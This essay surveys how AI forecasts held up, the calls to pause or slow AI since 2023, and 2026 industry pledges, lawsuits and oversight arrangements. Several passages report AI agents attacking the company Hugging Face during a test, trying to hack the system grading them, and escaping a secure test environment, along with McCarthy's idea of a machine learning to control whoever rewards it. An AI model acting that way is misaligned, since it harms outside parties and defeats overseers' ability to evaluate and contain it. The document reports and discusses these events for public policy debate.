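| *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
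| Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd thinks company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. That is a generous test, because a forecast could be wrong by a factor of three and still pass.

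His explanation for his own errors probably applies to many other forecasters. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. He therefore often predicted a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the faster pace continued, so these forecasts underestimated progress.

Some of the errors are less exact than they look. At the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, but that was five of only fifteen problems, and earlier models had already solved three of the fifteen between them. Todd gives a higher result, 53%, for the end of 2025, perhaps because the test's problems change over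 time.

### A story about 2026

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote the essay "What 2026 Looks Like". He told a story for each year, imagining the most plausible next step from the year before. For *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked him to grade the essay.

Many of his predictions were right. Before ChatGPT existed, he predicted that excitement about chatbots would grow through 2023 and that their revenue would cover the cost of training them. He expected developers to improve models by letting them write notes to themselves and by having several work together, which is roughly how today's reasoning models and agents work. He also expected useful AI assistants in 2026, with no effect yet on economic growth. He predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, but expected them two years later than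 they happened.

He thinks he was wrong about propaganda. In the essay, AI persuades and censors so effectively that Western liberals and conservatives use separate internets by 2026. He also expected new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024. He expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used programming, mathematics and web research instead.

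Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He was grading his own essay, and because it gave no probabilities, nobody can score it as strictly as the panel's forecasts. But an essay can raise questions that a panel might never be asked, an advantage that scores don't measure. In 2021, for example, few people were asking whether AI models would write notes to themselves.

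### What good scores leave out

The forecasts in Todd's comparison are less independent than they look. If the faster pace after 2024 raised test scores, task lengths and revenue together, then forecasters who missed all three made a single mistake. Success in one period also isn't enough to show that a forecaster understands AI, because someone who always predicted twice as much progress as the experts would have done well since 2024 and very badly in the 1960s.

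Benchmarks also cover only work that someone can grade. Test designers need problems with a clear starting point and a definite answer, preferably one that a computer can check. Developers can train models on the same kind of problem because a program can grade each attempt immediately. So AI tends to improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test, and benchmark scores overstate its progress on other tasks.

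Two comparisons suggest that AI models do much worse at ordinary work than on benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two lead its index of AI capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. Naam estimated that, at an 80% success rate, benchmarks implied tasks 33 times as long as those AI completed at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those it completed at Google. At the OpenAI ratio, a model with a benchmark time horizon of sixteen hours would manage the same success rate there only on jobs of up to about half an hour. The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on other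 tests.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that even an AI that did ordinary work well might change society slowly. They compared AI with electricity and the internet. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues gave the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years.

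For example, if a hypothetical drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve, using AI to make discovery ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4. Making discovery a hundred times as fast saves only about four more months. After that, faster trials would help patients much more than better AI, a conclusion Kapoor and colleagues also draw. They ask whether regulators could safely approve drugs faster, for example by replacing some testing with computer simulation, and they criticise people who mention the delay only to dismiss AI.

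The forecasts that can now be checked give their argument mixed support. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. At the end of 2025, AI was assisting with only about one work task in eighteen. But revenue has grown faster than even the optimists predicted, and Kokotajlo, who expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, now counts billions. This fast adoption shows that slow institutions won't delay every effect of AI. It doesn't refute the claim that reorganisation is slow, because people can start using a chatbot without their employer reorganising anything.

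They may delay the harmful effects less than the useful ones. A company needs approval to sell a drug, but criminals can use AI for fraud or hacking without anyone's approval. Kapoor and colleagues therefore think that making AI systems behave as people intend is only one of many defences, and that society most neglects its ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own research

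Institutions would have less time to adapt if AI began to automate AI research, which is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November 2026 METR reported signs that AI was already speeding up this research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

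Faster coding would speed up research only until something else held it back, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. METR's November update tested that kind of judgment by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

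## Calls to pause or slow AI since 2023

At conferences in 2015 and 2017, AI researchers asked for more research and more care, but they did not ask anyone to stop. Some of them asked for a stop in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model.

### The six-month letter

In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, though other AI research could continue. They wanted the pause to include "all key actors" and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

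The signatories did not define "more powerful". A lab finds out what a model can do only after training it, so a workable pause would have needed a limit on something measurable beforehand, such as the amount of computation used in training.

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, as did Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical 2009 panel, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and one of the best-known sceptics about language models. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures at the start, and the institute's *FLI Open Letters* now lists 31,810. The signatories included heads of smaller AI companies and three research scientists at DeepMind, but nobody who ran DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Elon Musk signed in the same month he registered a new AI company.

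No lab paused. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected companies to stop, because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Others had also signed mainly to raise awareness. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist quoted by Murray, thought the letter would do so but doubted that a worldwide pause was possible. The letter probably did raise awareness. By September the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law and the US Congress had held hearings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Marcus, however, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

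In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included more than 100 professors of AI and, this time, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The executives could sign because the statement committed them to nothing specific. Some critics suspected them of seeking publicity, or regulations that would burden smaller competitors. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't explain why so many professors signed.

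### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". That spring he changed his forecast to 5 to 20 years, adding that he had little confidence in it.

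Hinton had long assumed that neural networks would improve as they became more like the brain, but he now suspected that they already had a better way of learning than the brain. He estimated that GPT-4 had at most a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in the brain, yet knew hundreds of times as much as any one person. Copies of a network can also share what they learn. If 10,000 copies each study a different subject, they can combine the changes in their connections so that every copy knows something of all 10,000, whereas people have to explain things to one another in sentences. The first argument is weaker, because a model reads far more than anyone could in a lifetime and may know more without learning better.

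Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that leading researchers, including him, had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away but now believed it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. Elsewhere he gave the same range as Hinton, 5 to 20 years. Language models had improved faster than he expected, and he knew of no reliable way to keep a smarter-than-human system to the goals people gave it. He also wrote that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work might do great harm. Robert Pollack, who had raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, had admitted to the same difficulty.

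Both men had seen machines do something they had thought was decades away. That was a good reason to shorten their timelines, but not in itself evidence that the machines would be dangerous.

### LeCun's objections

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, discussed the pause letter online with Andrew Ng in April 2023. He accepted regulation of products but called delaying research "a new wave of obscurantism". He has argued that language models lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world, and the ability to reason and plan. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much information through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text. In 2024 he wrote that people needed the beginnings of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat" before they worried about controlling AI smarter than themselves.

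One of his arguments was mathematical. A language model writes an answer in small pieces, each about the length of a short word. If every piece has a 1% chance of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of 100 pieces will be right 37% of the time (0.99 to the 100th power), and an answer of 1,000 pieces almost never. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that models can't notice and repair their mistakes. Newer models often do, and they write correct proofs and programs much longer than 1,000 pieces.

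LeCun's timeline was closer to Hinton's than their public quarrel suggested. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he thought it could easily take longer. They disagreed mainly about danger. LeCun argues that the desire to dominate evolved in social animals and has nothing to do with intelligence, so machines will not have it unless people build it in. John McCarthy made much the same argument in 1972, but he also pointed out that a machine rewarded at the press of a button might learn to control the person pressing it.

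Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody had designed the agents to want power. The incident is strong evidence against LeCun's reassurance as it applies to current systems, but weaker evidence about the systems he wants to build instead, which would plan within explicit goals and limits set by their designers.

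### Present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors objected to the letter for a different reason. Its first footnote cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, but they thought the signatories had misused it. They wrote that the harm came from companies that were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. They argued that the signatories' talk of "powerful digital minds" made the products sound more capable than they were and drew attention away from the people responsible.

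The signatories had in fact asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and proposed making companies liable for harm. But talk of extinction could unintentionally crowd out such subjects. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them but no less worried about present harms. The experiments are good evidence about public opinion, but they don't show how politicians and funders divide their time and money.

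### Whether the worried cried wolf

At a public discussion in late 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. The investor Sarah Guo added that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. Victorian doctors feared that train journeys could drive passengers mad, but nobody seems to have seriously argued that trains would kill everyone.

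Roose's charge is easier to check, because most of the warnings are in writing.

| Who gave the warning | What they predicted | When it can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the pause letter, March 2023 | No date or probability for a catastrophe | No date |
| Signatories of the extinction statement, May 2023 | No date or probability | No date |
| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
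| Bengio, 2023 | AI that matches or surpasses people in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Agents that might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | March to September 2027 |

None of these predictions has failed. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. If a forecaster spread a 10% chance evenly over those years, two years without a disaster should lower it only to about 9.4%. Smaller disasters were not expected yet either. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050, but only a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. These figures imply a chance of about 15% by 2031.

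Other people did raise alarms about systems that proved fairly harmless. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a far weaker model, for fear that people would misuse it. It released the full version nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy group, put models trained with as few as 10^23 arithmetic operations in a class that might threaten humanity's existence if they were badly misaligned. Meta had already given away a model trained with more. Limits that low make later ones less convincing, even though proposing a cautious limit doesn't mean predicting a disaster above it.

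Critics have a better complaint about warnings without dates, because no period without a disaster can refute them. Even Amodei's warning is hard to test. He wrote that agents might become *capable* of such an attack, so the absence of one in 2027 would not prove him wrong. The signatories of the pause letter treated the matter as urgent, but labs trained many models more powerful than GPT-4 over the next three years without a catastrophe, so there was none for a six-month pause to prevent.

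### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by Hinton and Bengio, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition was to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. According to dig.watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*, governments still saw the AI race as essential to national security.

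This request was narrower than the 2023 one because it would have left ordinary AI research alone, but the restriction could have been permanent. Researchers have disagreed about these dangers since the 1950s, so they might never reach a consensus. The signatories would presumably accept that, because they thought going ahead without a consensus was worse.

### Company leaders ask to slow down

In 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies joined the calls to slow down. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that slower development might be good for the world if its competitors agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion and noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling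 them dangerous.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published his essay on pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him the same day, all within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

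Amodei argued for slowing down now because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misbehaving agents might do once they were more capable. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that their governments then negotiate with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his comparison with Cold War treaties, which capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

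He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made "little sense", because nobody could have used the time well. He compared studying the dangers of agents on that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has a point about technical research, but it doesn't apply to the signatories' other goals. Governments could have begun setting up regulators and training auditors in 2023, using the models that existed then. The largest companies didn't agree to a common system of outside audits until September 2026.

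### Two lawsuits, an accord and a compact

On 18 September four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to compete less, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They did not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lawyer also warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies governed its safety. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to permit talks between the companies. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

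The subscribers also did not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A week later, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, without needing its competitors' agreement, because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment.

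On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. They voluntarily promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments may make AI safer, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that officials were considering making them binding. But they don't address the speed of AI development,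 which the leaders of several of these companies had been discussing two weeks earlier.

In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI companies in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices and used the companies' own warnings as evidence. Four of the defendants, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, also faced a separate lawsuit that accused them of agreeing to slow down.

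In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed principles for legislation. One was a waiting period before a company could use a new model to improve the next. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic would start with 14 days, although Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90. The company was also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading, so investors did not seem to expect these promises to cost it much.

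The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had signed the 2023 letter, called the offer hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 85. He supposed that dangerous self-improvement might take six more generations of models. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 12 weeks in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk. These figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

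On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments can easily agree that people should stay in control, but they will find it harder to agree on what a company must do when its tests suggest that people might lose control.

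### The case against slowing down

The American government mostly opposed slowing AI down because it feared losing its lead over China. Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. In August the investor David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where people queue for driving licences. Amodei replied that whether regulation helps "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, 2026).

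Researchers such as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect institutions to limit the pace anyway, and would rather prepare society to withstand harm than slow AI down. Slowing down also delays benefits. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The benefits lost to a delay rarely settle the argument on their own. If AI would save a million lives a year, a year's delay would lose a million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Most people who take the danger seriously think a year of good safety research would do at least that. The main question is therefore whether a delay would reduce the danger at all. It could increase the danger if careful companies stopped and careless ones caught up. Hinton gave this as his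 reason for not signing the 2023 letter, saying that if Americans stopped, the Chinese would not.

### The comparison with 1974

The Future of Life Institute had modeled its 2017 Asilomar conference on the geneticists' meeting there, but the 2023 letter did not mention the geneticists' moratorium. Its footnotes cited as precedents four practices that few businesses depended on: human cloning, inherited genetic changes, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and eugenics.

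| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | The AI pause, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the field | Small, with one main funder | A few companies able to train larger models, but a vast number of developers |
| Who asked | Leading scientists who would stop their own experiments | Mostly people outside the leading labs |
| Commercial stakes | Small, though universities were about to seek a patent | Billions of dollars already invested |
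| Ability to contain the danger | Sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria | No agreed safeguards, and models that people could copy |
| What would end the pause | A conference within about a year, then graded rules | At least six months, and rules that nobody yet knew how to write |

In one respect the AI pause should have been easier. By 1974 many laboratories could join DNA cheaply, but only a few companies had the chips and money to train anything larger than GPT-4. A government could have dealt with them quickly. In June 2026 the US government issued an order that cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, which the Forecasting Research Institute mentions because its panel had just given only a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's first release by 2030. (This order came after the release, so it did not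 count.)

But with so few companies, each had more to lose by stopping. The geneticists gave up some months of work and perhaps the credit for a discovery, while a company that paused alone in 2023 might have lost its customers, investors and many of its staff. Senior employees of several labs acknowledged this "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" in July 2026. Under the letter's terms, any important company could block the pause by refusing to join, as one French laboratory's refusal had defeated Leo Szilard's plan for secrecy in 1939.

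The geneticists were also waiting for a specific event, a conference to review a short list of postponed experiments. Blue and Hogan point out that the AI researchers worked in the opposite order, publishing their principles in 2017 and asking for a pause six years later. Those principles were too vague to establish which models were safe to train. If the labs had paused, they would probably still have had no method for making any system safe beyond a reasonable doubt when the six months ended. They would then have had to choose between extending the pause and abandoning its purpose.

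OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were more like the geneticists' moratorium of 1974, because the company stopped its own work over a danger that work had created. But the geneticists stopped before anything had gone wrong, and nearly every laboratory in their field stopped with them.

### Examiners inside the company

Amodei modeled his plan for evaluators on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR similar access and compared them to resident bank examiners. Examiners watch a business while it operates, so the comparison suits a company that intends to keep working. The evaluators could also make a later agreement to slow down more credible, since competitors would have some way of knowing whether Anthropic was keeping to it.

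Bank examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR's staff examine Anthropic at its invitation and can only report what they find. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and it has removed much of the best evidence from METR's assessment of its research. Examiners can also compare a bank's reserves with a required minimum, but nobody has agreed on such a figure for the risk of losing control of an AI system. Even in banking, legal powers and clear figures did not prevent Silicon Valley Bank from failing in 2023. The Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses there but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.
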